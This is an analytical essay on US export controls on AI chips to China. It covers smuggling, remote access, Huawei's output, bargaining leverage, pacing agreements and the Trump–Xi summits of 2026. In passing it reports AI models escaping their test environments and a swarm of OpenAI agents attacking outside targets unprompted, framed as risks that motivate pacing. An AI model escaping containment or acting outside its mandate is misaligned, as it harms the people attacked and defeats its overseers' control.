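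Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence for large-scale smuggling comes from customs records. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, whereas China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Legal shipments of ordinary servers explain some of the discrepancy. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and they argue that only AI servers are that expensive. They estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Average prices can't identify individual machines, so the evidence supports large-scale smuggling more strongly than it supports any exact total.

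Other chips reach Chinese companies without crossing the Chinese border. The server maker Inspur has been on the American blacklist since 2023, but its Californian subsidiary Aivres has not. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026), Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of it was computers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and they ended up serving ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers.

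The US government knew little about Chinese firms' legal rental of Nvidia chips overseas. An American agency was still mapping the practice in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), an article from a Russian outlet, relayed a South China Morning Post report that remote access would grow from about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

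ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use distant data centres for large training runs, because signals take longer to reach them. That seems a weak reason, since training needs fast connections between the chips, and engineers can wait a fraction of a second longer for a result. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If those reports are right, Washington can reduce remote access within weeks.

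The Commerce Department can also fail to act for months. American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department also delayed blacklisting Megaspeed, although Treasury Secretary Bessent and others pressed for it. It blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after the affair had become public.

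Huawei's production will narrow the gap more slowly, but Washington can't reverse that by enforcing the rules better. China makes enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in later. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

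If Chinese memory makers expand as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But China doesn't need to match Nvidia's worldwide sales to supply its own laboratories, and Huawei has shelved its plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

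### Efficient algorithms and the case against chips as a bargaining chip

Chatham House argued in April 2026 that even well-enforced controls would lose their power, because AI progress depends less and less on raw computing power. Developers also improve models through better algorithms and model design and cheaper inference. Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly capable model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It adds that countries benefit from AI by using it widely, and that the smaller models that suit many applications don't need the most advanced chips. It concludes that China will find a way around any single point of control.

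The usual reply is that efficiency gains also help whoever has more compute. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. An algorithm that doubles what each unit can do gives them the equivalent of 18 and two, so the ratio is still nine to one. The country with more compute may also find the next improvement sooner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that less compute makes experiments harder to run, and that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

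This reply works well for predicting who will have the best model, but less well for predicting when a country will reach a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack. If the compute needed to reach that level fell by two-thirds each year, a country with a ninth of the compute would get there two years later. The reply also depends on both countries benefiting equally from new methods. China may gain more if its companies can copy American companies without paying for the research, and Parrack warns that stolen model weights or algorithmic secrets could suddenly eliminate much of the American lead.

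How much pressure the compute gap puts on Beijing depends on what Beijing wants from AI. If it mainly fears being permanently second, efficiency gains don't help it much. But if it would be content to get certain abilities a couple of years late, the gap gives Washington less leverage.

Chatham House also argues mostly against the hope that chip controls alone will stop China from developing advanced AI. Leverage doesn't require that, because China could keep advancing and still make large concessions to get more chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies. Its strongest point against the bargaining argument is that chips are smuggled into China, and Beijing has little reason to make concessions for chips its companies can already get.

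### How much of the gap comes from the controls

Washington can offer to lift the controls, but that would close only the part of the compute gap that the controls cause. The rest comes mainly from American companies' spending.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the total compute gap at ten to one and says that the American boom in data-centre investment has no Chinese equivalent. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

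A comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, roughly attributes the compute gap to two factors. American companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones, and Huawei's systems delivered about half as much compute for the money. Together, these factors give the United States an eightfold to tenfold lead. On these numbers, removing China's hardware disadvantage would still leave the United States with a fourfold to fivefold lead.

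At an assumed price of around $20,000, Huawei's best chip of 2026 does about 3.4 times less arithmetic per dollar than Nvidia's B300, according to Epoch AI. But it may move as much data to and from memory per dollar, which is often the limit on inference (running finished models). The controls therefore raise the cost of training more than the cost of inference.

The difference in spending is partly a result of the controls, because Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. With free access they would probably buy many more, though perhaps not as many as American companies, which have much higher AI revenue.

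The Institute for Progress estimates that the controls have a much larger effect. It looked only at the new compute each country would acquire in 2026. With no American chip exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much as China. If Washington approved the B30A, a less powerful Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed to sell to China, the ratio would fall below four to one. In the most aggressive export scenario, in which other American chip companies also sell comparable chips, China would acquire 1.1 times as much as the United States. Both export scenarios depend on Chinese companies buying the chips in large numbers, and the reported limits on H200 purchases suggest that Beijing might not let them. New purchases also vary much more than the total stock, which includes chips from earlier years.

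In most of these estimates, the controls account for at least half of the gap, but the United States would probably stay ahead without them. Easing them could therefore be worth a lot to Beijing even if it did not close the gap.

### When the controls would be worth most in a trade

It is better to trade a restriction early if its effect weakens over time, and to keep it if its effect grows each year. Two scenarios that Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026 show how much depends on which of these is true of the chip controls. To measure the American lead, Rhodium divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad.

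In the transactional scenario, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American AI compute through the large American cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, Washington closes off remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production:

| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese expansion | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
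| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7x (peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

The assumption about Chinese chip output produces the whole spread within each row. Fast expansion adds roughly the same amount of Chinese compute in both scenarios. Under strict enforcement, it raises China's 2030 compute from about 6% of the US level to 20%, or about 14 percentage points. In the transactional scenario, it raises China's compute from 20% to 33%, or about 13 points. The effect looks much larger under strict enforcement, where the gap shrinks from 17x to 5x, partly because the same addition changes the ratio more when China has little other compute.

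If Washington follows the transactional path, the gap peaks in 2027 and then shrinks whether or not Chinese production does well, so the best time to trade is around the peak. But by then Washington would already have given away much of the relief it could offer. It would have to threaten to cut off access instead, and this threat would weaken as China made more of its own chips.

If export controls are strictly enforced, the best time for Washington to trade them for an agreement depends on how fast China's chip factories expand. If they expand slowly, the American compute lead grows from 12x in 2027 to 17x in 2030, and Washington gains by waiting. If they expand quickly, the lead falls to 5x by 2030, and Washington would do better to trade in 2027.

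Washington would have to decide whether to wait until 2030 before it knew if expansion would be slow or fast. If leverage rises in proportion to the ratio of American to Chinese compute, waiting is better only if slow expansion is at least 58% likely, because 0.58 × 17 + 0.42 × 5 is about 12, the ratio in 2027. But it makes more sense to look at how much compute China has, which would be about 8% of the American total in 2027 and, in 2030, 6% with slow expansion or 20% with fast expansion. Waiting would therefore lower China's share by two percentage points or raise it by 12, so on this measure it is better only if slow expansion is at least 83% likely.

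Epoch AI's figures make slow expansion look more likely. Even in its optimistic case, most of the growth in Huawei's output comes after 2028. This suggests that Washington could hold the controls until 2028 without losing much to Huawei, while holding them until 2030 would be riskier. This assumes strict enforcement. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled middle path is more likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep falling in and out of favour.

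Progress in AI could also bring the deadline forward. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over what happens once models can build their successors without human help. If this gives the leading country a decisive advantage within months, the compute gap just before that point is the one that matters, and a larger gap in 2030 would come too late to bargain with. If the effects are gradual, the US and China have more time to negotiate.

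The two governments may also disagree about how many chips Chinese factories will be able to make. Beijing could turn down an offer in 2027 because it expects to have plenty of its own chips by 2030, while Washington could hold out for better terms because it expects China to still be short of them.

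## Whether a lead or near-parity makes an agreement more likely

An American lead in compute makes racing less attractive to China and more attractive to the United States. Defenders of the export controls mostly discuss the effect on China. But a pacing agreement needs both governments to sign, and a government that expects to win the race has less reason to sign.

### The American side of the example

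To extend the earlier example, suppose that racing with a large lead is worth 60 to the United States and a pacing agreement is worth 55. Washington would refuse the agreement, even though the controls have cut the value of China's no-deal outcome to 30 and Beijing may be ready to sign.

Washington would reconsider only if it thought unrestrained development was dangerous. Let L be the loss it expects from that danger, meaning the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage. Racing is then worth 60 − L, while a deal that removes the danger is worth 55, so Washington prefers the deal if L is more than 5. If a catastrophe would destroy the whole 60, a probability of just over 8% is enough. If the deal only halves the danger, it is worth 55 − L/2, so L has to exceed 10, which means a probability of about 17%.

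Weaker controls would leave Washington less tempted to race. Suppose that racing without any controls is worth 50 to the United States, and that every point the controls take from China's no-deal outcome adds half a point to the American one. How hard Washington has to press depends on p, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington keeps its word:

| p | Points the controls must take from China | American no-deal outcome | Expected loss at which Washington signs |
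| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 5 | 52.5 | none needed |
| 0.8 | 10 | 55 | anything above 0 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 57.5 | above 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 60 | above 5 |

Distrust therefore makes an agreement less likely in two ways. Washington has to press a distrustful Beijing harder, and the extra pressure makes racing look better to Washington.

Fear of the technology makes racing worse for both countries. If each expected to lose 5 from unrestrained development, racing without any controls would be worth 45 to each. The United States would then prefer the agreement, and China would accept it if it fully trusted Washington. In this example, a shared fear of disaster can make having no deal worse for China, as the controls do, without making the United States less willing to agree.

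An American government may also overestimate the benefits of winning the AI race. *Contain and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the premise that China could still build powerful AI after the United States had done so, and proposes a treaty under which both countries limit their development and check each other's compliance. If the United States would need such a treaty even after winning, it gains less from the race than it seems to, unless it plans to use its superiority to stop China by force.

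### The case for a truce between equals

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that if China had caught up with the United States in AI, both countries should want to stop racing. They were responding to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. It matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced a better model.

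Their analogy is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent has ten miles to go. If both start at the beginning, they should agree to cancel the race. Near parity, each country has to take the possibility of defeat seriously, which makes racing worth less on average and much riskier.

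A simple calculation shows how close the race has to be for both countries to want a truce. Suppose victory scores 100, a truce 50 and defeat 0, and each country values an outcome at the square root of its score, a common way to represent risk aversion. The truce is then worth about 7.1 to each country, and racing is worth ten times that country's chance of winning. Each country prefers the truce unless its chance of winning is above about 71%, in which case only its rival wants to stop.

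Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that an AI race has no finish line and that rewards may grow faster than the lead itself. A model 5% better than the rival's might bring a 5% gain, while one 10% better might bring 20%. In such a race, the leader should invest more the further ahead it gets. But they argue that when the two sides are level, a small lead brings little, and the rival can cancel it out by investing as much.

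But a rival can match only the investment it knows about. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a country that secretly got slightly ahead might pull far ahead before the other reacted. Near-parity could then make both a truce and cheating on it more attractive.

Anthropic takes the opposite view of a close race. It argues that companies under pressure from a near rival will release models without careful testing, and that governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. That is evidence of weak safety practices in China, but it doesn't show that a close race caused them, since a laboratory far behind also has reason to neglect safety. Even if Anthropic is right about the danger, near-parity could still make an agreement more likely, because the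 danger gives both countries a reason to end the race.

Whether the race is close depends on the measure. In May 2026 Anthropic said American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, a modest gap compared with the American lead in compute. If Beijing judges its prospects by its models and Washington judges its own by its chips, each may think it is doing well enough to refuse a deal.

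In 2025, Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two countries would share control and tax revenue equally and get the most powerful systems at the same time. Each would still worry that the other was racing in secret. Goldstein and Salib answered that the best models probably need industrial sites too large to hide, and that the parties would have to watch only the most advanced work. They contrasted the joint laboratory with attempts to keep chips from China.

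### Throttling in exchange for pacing

Pressure is central to Goldstein and Salib's October 2026 proposal. They now propose to trade "throttling" for pacing, with Washington threatening to throttle China if it refuses the deal. By accepting, China would avoid throttling, and the deal would also bind the United States and wouldn't fix China in second place.

Washington could slow Chinese AI in several ways, some much faster than others. American officials can restrict remote access within weeks and pursue smugglers harder. American developers could also do more to prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic thinks large-scale distillation is one of the main reasons Chinese laboratories have kept up. Tighter limits on chipmaking machines would take longer to work and would need Dutch and Japanese help.

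Some of these measures are easier to trade than others. Washington could license more rentals in a deal, but it could hardly promise to tolerate smuggling or the copying of American models. To reward China for signing, it would have to offer legal access to replace what it had cut off.

A threat is believable if the government making it would want to carry it out after talks failed. The threat of throttling is fairly believable because many American officials want tighter controls anyway. In the example, taking another five points from China's no-deal outcome adds 2.5 points to the American no-deal outcome. Washington would therefore carry out the threat unless Chinese retaliation, such as limits on mineral exports, lowered the American outcome by more than 2.5 points.

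The promise to stop throttling is harder to believe, for the same reason. If Washington gains from holding China back, Beijing will doubt that it would stop once China had signed. The promise is more believable if Washington would lose something by breaking it. A pacing agreement can create that loss if American leaders fear unrestrained Chinese development, can observe China's restraint, and expect that restraint to end if throttling resumes.

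Washington began restricting one of China's main sources of compute with the November rule on remote access, before asking for pacing in return. It could still offer licences under the rule as relief, but Beijing would then be making concessions to regain access it had until recently.

Much of the 2025 argument remains, although the proposal has changed from a joint laboratory to a threat. That argument applied to equals, and a country close to winning had no reason to stop. It also dealt mainly with the danger that one country would dominate the other, which a leader can avoid by winning. The 2026 article opens with models that escaped their test environments, and winning offers no protection from those. The leader therefore has its own reason to stop, and the threat of throttling gives the follower another. Goldstein and Salib still want a settlement that neither country dominates, but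 they have changed their minds about how to get one, or at least about how much pressure it takes.

### Using a lead to slow down

The United States can also use a lead without bargaining over it. If its models are a year ahead of China's, it can spend part of that year testing and securing them and still be first. This requires neither China's agreement nor its trust in American promises.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development and to negotiate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI was starting to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

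His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, a step Anthropic committed to take on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as verification allowed. Companies would keep training models throughout but take enough time to make each one safe.

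In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarised the last step in November as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the White House's work on an incident hotline with Beijing. He rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed US legislation that would pace the most advanced models and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

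Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is as long as the entire American lead Anthropic hopes to secure, and longer than the lead of several months it estimated in May. If only American companies slowed down that much, Chinese companies that kept up their pace would reach those abilities first. But Chinese companies might slow down too, because a company that advances partly by copying American models slows down when those models do. A shortage of chips would slow it further. Export controls can therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down alone.

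Parrack makes a fuller case that the United States can accept pacing, defined as running research on the most advanced AI below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. Pacing might cause little delay overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Slower research would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft.

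The main argument is that the American advantage lies more in compute than in a few months of research. In Parrack's figures, a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute and 1.9 times the research speed of its Chinese counterpart, which implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The American laboratory could match its counterpart's speed with about 29% of its own compute. With about 57%, it would have twice the Chinese laboratory's research compute and work about 1.4 times as fast, leaving the rest available for safety, security and customers.

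The compute advantage also matters if Chinese models become just as good, because the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount once, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for deployment. If four American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14.

One of Parrack's three objections is that China might pool its compute while American companies stay separate. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, split equally among four laboratories, each would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project, which is still a lead but a smaller one.

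A more serious objection is that export controls might fail. In Rhodium Group's scenario of looser controls and fast Chinese expansion, the American lead falls to three to one by 2030. If each laboratory's advantage shrank in proportion, a compute advantage of 3.5 times would fall to about 1.2 times, and American research would be only about 8% faster. A laboratory with such a small advantage could not slow down much without falling behind.

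Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A plan to spend twice as much on research as China requires knowing what China spends. The top of ChinaTalk's range for China's compute is about 1.7 times its central estimate. If American companies planned around the central estimate and the top of the range was right, they would spend only about 1.2 times as much as China.

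How much a slowdown would reduce the US lead also depends on which safety measures companies adopt. Astral Codex Ten estimates that concrete safety demands would slow American progress by perhaps 1–2%, which is trivial beside a tenfold compute advantage. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a much more demanding measure, in which companies agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. That alone could use up a nine-to-one lead. The group thinks domestic pacing is valuable despite the threat of China, and wants it to become international as early as possible.

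In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) also rejects the claim that China would win if the United States slowed its AI development, arguing that this claim is based on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. If Vagle and Parrack are right, Washington doesn't need an agreement before slowing down.

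However, slowing down unilaterally would weaken Washington's bargaining position. American restraint is one of China's main gains from a pacing agreement, and China would get some of it without giving anything in return. If this raised China's no-deal outcome in the example from 30 to 36, China would sign only if p was at least 0.64, up from 0.4. A slowdown might also raise p by convincing Beijing that Washington takes the danger seriously, but the increase would have to be large. Washington could limit the loss of leverage by slowing down somewhat on its own and offering to slow down further if China did too.

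The more chips Washington lets China buy as part of a deal, the less safely it can slow its own AI development if the deal collapses.

### Terms for a leader and a follower

Friedman objects that Washington would find Beijing's terms unacceptable, and that Beijing would find Washington's unacceptable. This objection is strongest if both governments care only about who is first. If they also care about wealth and safety, they have more to bargain over. In the example, racing under the controls is worth 60 to the United States and 30 to China, a total of 90, while the agreement is worth 55 and 45, a total of 100. Better terms for the United States could therefore leave both countries better off than racing.

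Keeping the chip controls in place under the agreement, as Amodei wants, would be one way to improve the terms for the United States. If this moved five points from China to the United States, the agreement would be worth 60 to Washington and 40 to Beijing. Washington would then sign if it saw any danger in the race, but Beijing would need p to be at least 0.5 instead of 0.4. The follower therefore needs more trust to accept terms that favour the leader.

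Beijing has reasons to withhold that trust. A Townhall columnist told a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends that Washington assure Beijing it won't use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, so that Chinese leaders feel able to take precautions. The United States would give up little by doing so, but a promise about how it would use its superiority is hard to verify.

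Ziegler's proposal for an equal ceiling on both countries' best models is more promising. The follower would have the same right as the leader to build the best permitted model, while the leader, with more compute, could run many more copies of it. Chinese companies might take only several months to catch up.

Which country benefits from a ceiling would depend on what it limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that limits both the scale of training and dangerous research. If only training were limited, the follower could catch up by learning to use the permitted computation better. A limit on research could preserve the leader's advantage in algorithms, so Beijing would probably want to catch up before it took effect.

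Even with an equal ceiling, the country with more compute could pull ahead faster if the agreement collapsed, so Beijing would have reason to ask for chips. Compromise is easier over chips than over first place because Washington can sell chips in stages. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* judges chip sales by their effect on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. It criticises a January 2026 rule that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as the United States does, because the rule could allow two million sales. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those sales would add about 70% to China's compute on ChinaTalk's central estimate. Selling fewer chips, in stages as China kept its promises, could narrow the gap without closing it.

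It therefore seems possible to satisfy both countries with a common ceiling on the best models, a lasting but smaller American advantage in compute, and chip sales that depend on compliance. These terms would fail if Beijing insisted on equal compute, or if Washington insisted on better models as well as more chips. Washington could not accept them while it pursued Anthropic's aim of a 12-to-24-month lead in capabilities. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese experts were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it, so they may be more open to one than their government.

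Governments that can't agree on a ceiling can still make their own systems safer. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests that the two governments start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. They could take either step without settling who stays ahead, and would need little leverage from chip export controls to do so.

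## Whether the United States would trade the controls, and for what

A deal to sell China chips in stages, as China keeps its promises on AI, would need a US government willing to make that trade. President Biden's national security adviser regards the controls as too important to trade. The Trump administration has traded several controls, but for money, minerals and farm purchases, and none of its published deals with China includes a limit on AI.

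### A control that is not for sale

Sullivan opposes negotiating over the controls because, as he told The Wire China, advanced AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that America "should never surrender". A government that took this position would have to offer something other than chips in return for an agreement, most plausibly restraint by its own AI companies.

The security argument for the controls makes any trade awkward. In 2025 the administration agreed to license some chips for a share of the revenue, which does nothing to reduce the danger officials cite when they restrict chips. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that the deal made American security principles "negotiable for the right fee" (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

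If China capped its most capable models, part of the military risk would shrink. Someone who accepts Sullivan's reasoning therefore has a better case for trading chips for AI limits than for anything else China could offer. That case still isn't strong, because China could also use the chips to run models far below any likely cap for surveillance or electronic warfare.

### What Washington has taken in exchange

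The Trump administration loosened export controls on China at least four times in 2025. None of these decisions came with a published term on AI safety.

| When | What Washington loosened | What it received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | New controls on chip design software and aircraft parts | Looser Chinese controls on rare earth magnets, according to officials |
| July and August 2025 | The ban on Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 | 15% of the revenue, and possibly magnets |
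| November 2025 | A rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, for one year | Mineral exports, soybean purchases and action against fentanyl |
| December 2025 | The ban on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | 25% of the revenue |

It is unclear what Washington got in return for agreeing to license exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. On 9 April 2025 the administration in effect banned its export in a letter to Nvidia. According to Rhodium Group, Trump raised tariffs on China to 125% the same day, and China had just put seven rare earths under export control. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold chips. In July the company announced that the White House had assured it of licences, and officials said for the first time that they had always intended the ban as leverage.

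Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the ban on selling H20 chips to China had been traded away. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that the administration had given it up in return for rare earth magnets, but Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate shortly before that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". If Beijing can't tell whether it got the H20 by supplying magnets, it also can't tell what it would have to offer for the next chip.

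The 15% share came later. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst, told Gordon that Washington had already signalled that it would grant the licences as part of a trade truce, and added the charge to raise revenue. Bessent called the arrangement "the model and the beta test" for other industries.

The November 2025 deal was a much clearer exchange. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each government would do. Washington suspended its rule on affiliates for a year from 10 November. China suspended the mineral controls it had announced in October and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It also agreed to stop shipping certain fentanyl ingredients to North America and to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years. The deal shows that Washington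 can write an export control into an agreement with published terms and an expiry date, although it has not yet done so for AI.

Trump announced the H200 decision in a social media post on 8 December 2025. According to DW, he wrote that Nvidia could sell the chip to "approved customers" in China, that the United States would receive 25%, and that Xi had responded positively. The money would again come from American companies' sales. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) called the decision a concession to Beijing that set a harmful precedent for future negotiations.

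The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The exporter must show that American customers have enough chips and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. According to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, an American laboratory must also check each shipment, and buyers must certify that they intend no military use.

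The laboratory checks the chips, not the models that Chinese companies train on them. But the list shows how much Washington can require of a buyer through an export licence. It could have used the same legal powers to require Chinese buyers to publish safety tests of their models, or to let inspectors see how they used the chips.

Washington asked for so little partly because officials thought the sales were good for the United States anyway. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", and according to BIS, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. If they are right, Washington loses nothing by selling. But this defence weakens the sales as a reward for concessions, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions for chips that Washington already wants to sell it.

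### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each time, officials claimed more progress on AI than the two governments put in writing.

The White House fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), mentions neither AI nor chips. It covers an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases, rare earth shortages and two new boards for trade and investment. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and possibly working together on them. China announced a dialogue on AI. A week later, Washington had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

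Trump and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, gave conflicting accounts of what the leaders said about chips. Trump said Nvidia's chips had come up, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Greer said "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). They may both be right if the leaders discussed whether Chinese companies would buy H200s but not whether Washington would change its rules.

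Shortly before the meeting, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The licences covered up to about 750,000 chips, whose combined compute equals about 27% of ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute Chinese firms can use. Nothing published after the meeting links the licences to the talks on AI. Beijing held up the purchases, so no chips had shipped by the time Trump left.

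The new Board of Trade is also an unlikely place to link the two subjects, because it deals with "non-sensitive goods", which CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets as excluding advanced chips, AI and export controls.

The Washington summit produced the first written commitments on AI of Trump's second term. The two governments set up a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China confirmed the channel too, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). But the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what either government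 would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A pacing agreement between two countries would not be global, but it would need limits on American companies and some way for China to check them. Kratsios seems unlikely to accept either, and Washington has no reason to offer chips in exchange for limits it doesn't want.

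The leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Such an agreement would extend the 2024 Lima accord well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent was describing a conversation, not a published text. IANS reported that he also planned for the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release.

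Bessent separated these talks from the competition over chips, saying that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). He also said that the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls were unresolved.

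The two governments made some progress on AI in 2026 without trading chips for it. A defender of the controls could reply that the chip shortage made Beijing readier to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute instead attributes the momentum before the May summit at least partly to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities made Chinese officials worry about their own telecoms networks and infrastructure.

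### The November rule

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access, filed three days before the Shenzhen meeting, took effect on the day the leaders met.

Exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them, far fewer than serious AI developers rent. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between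 sites. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

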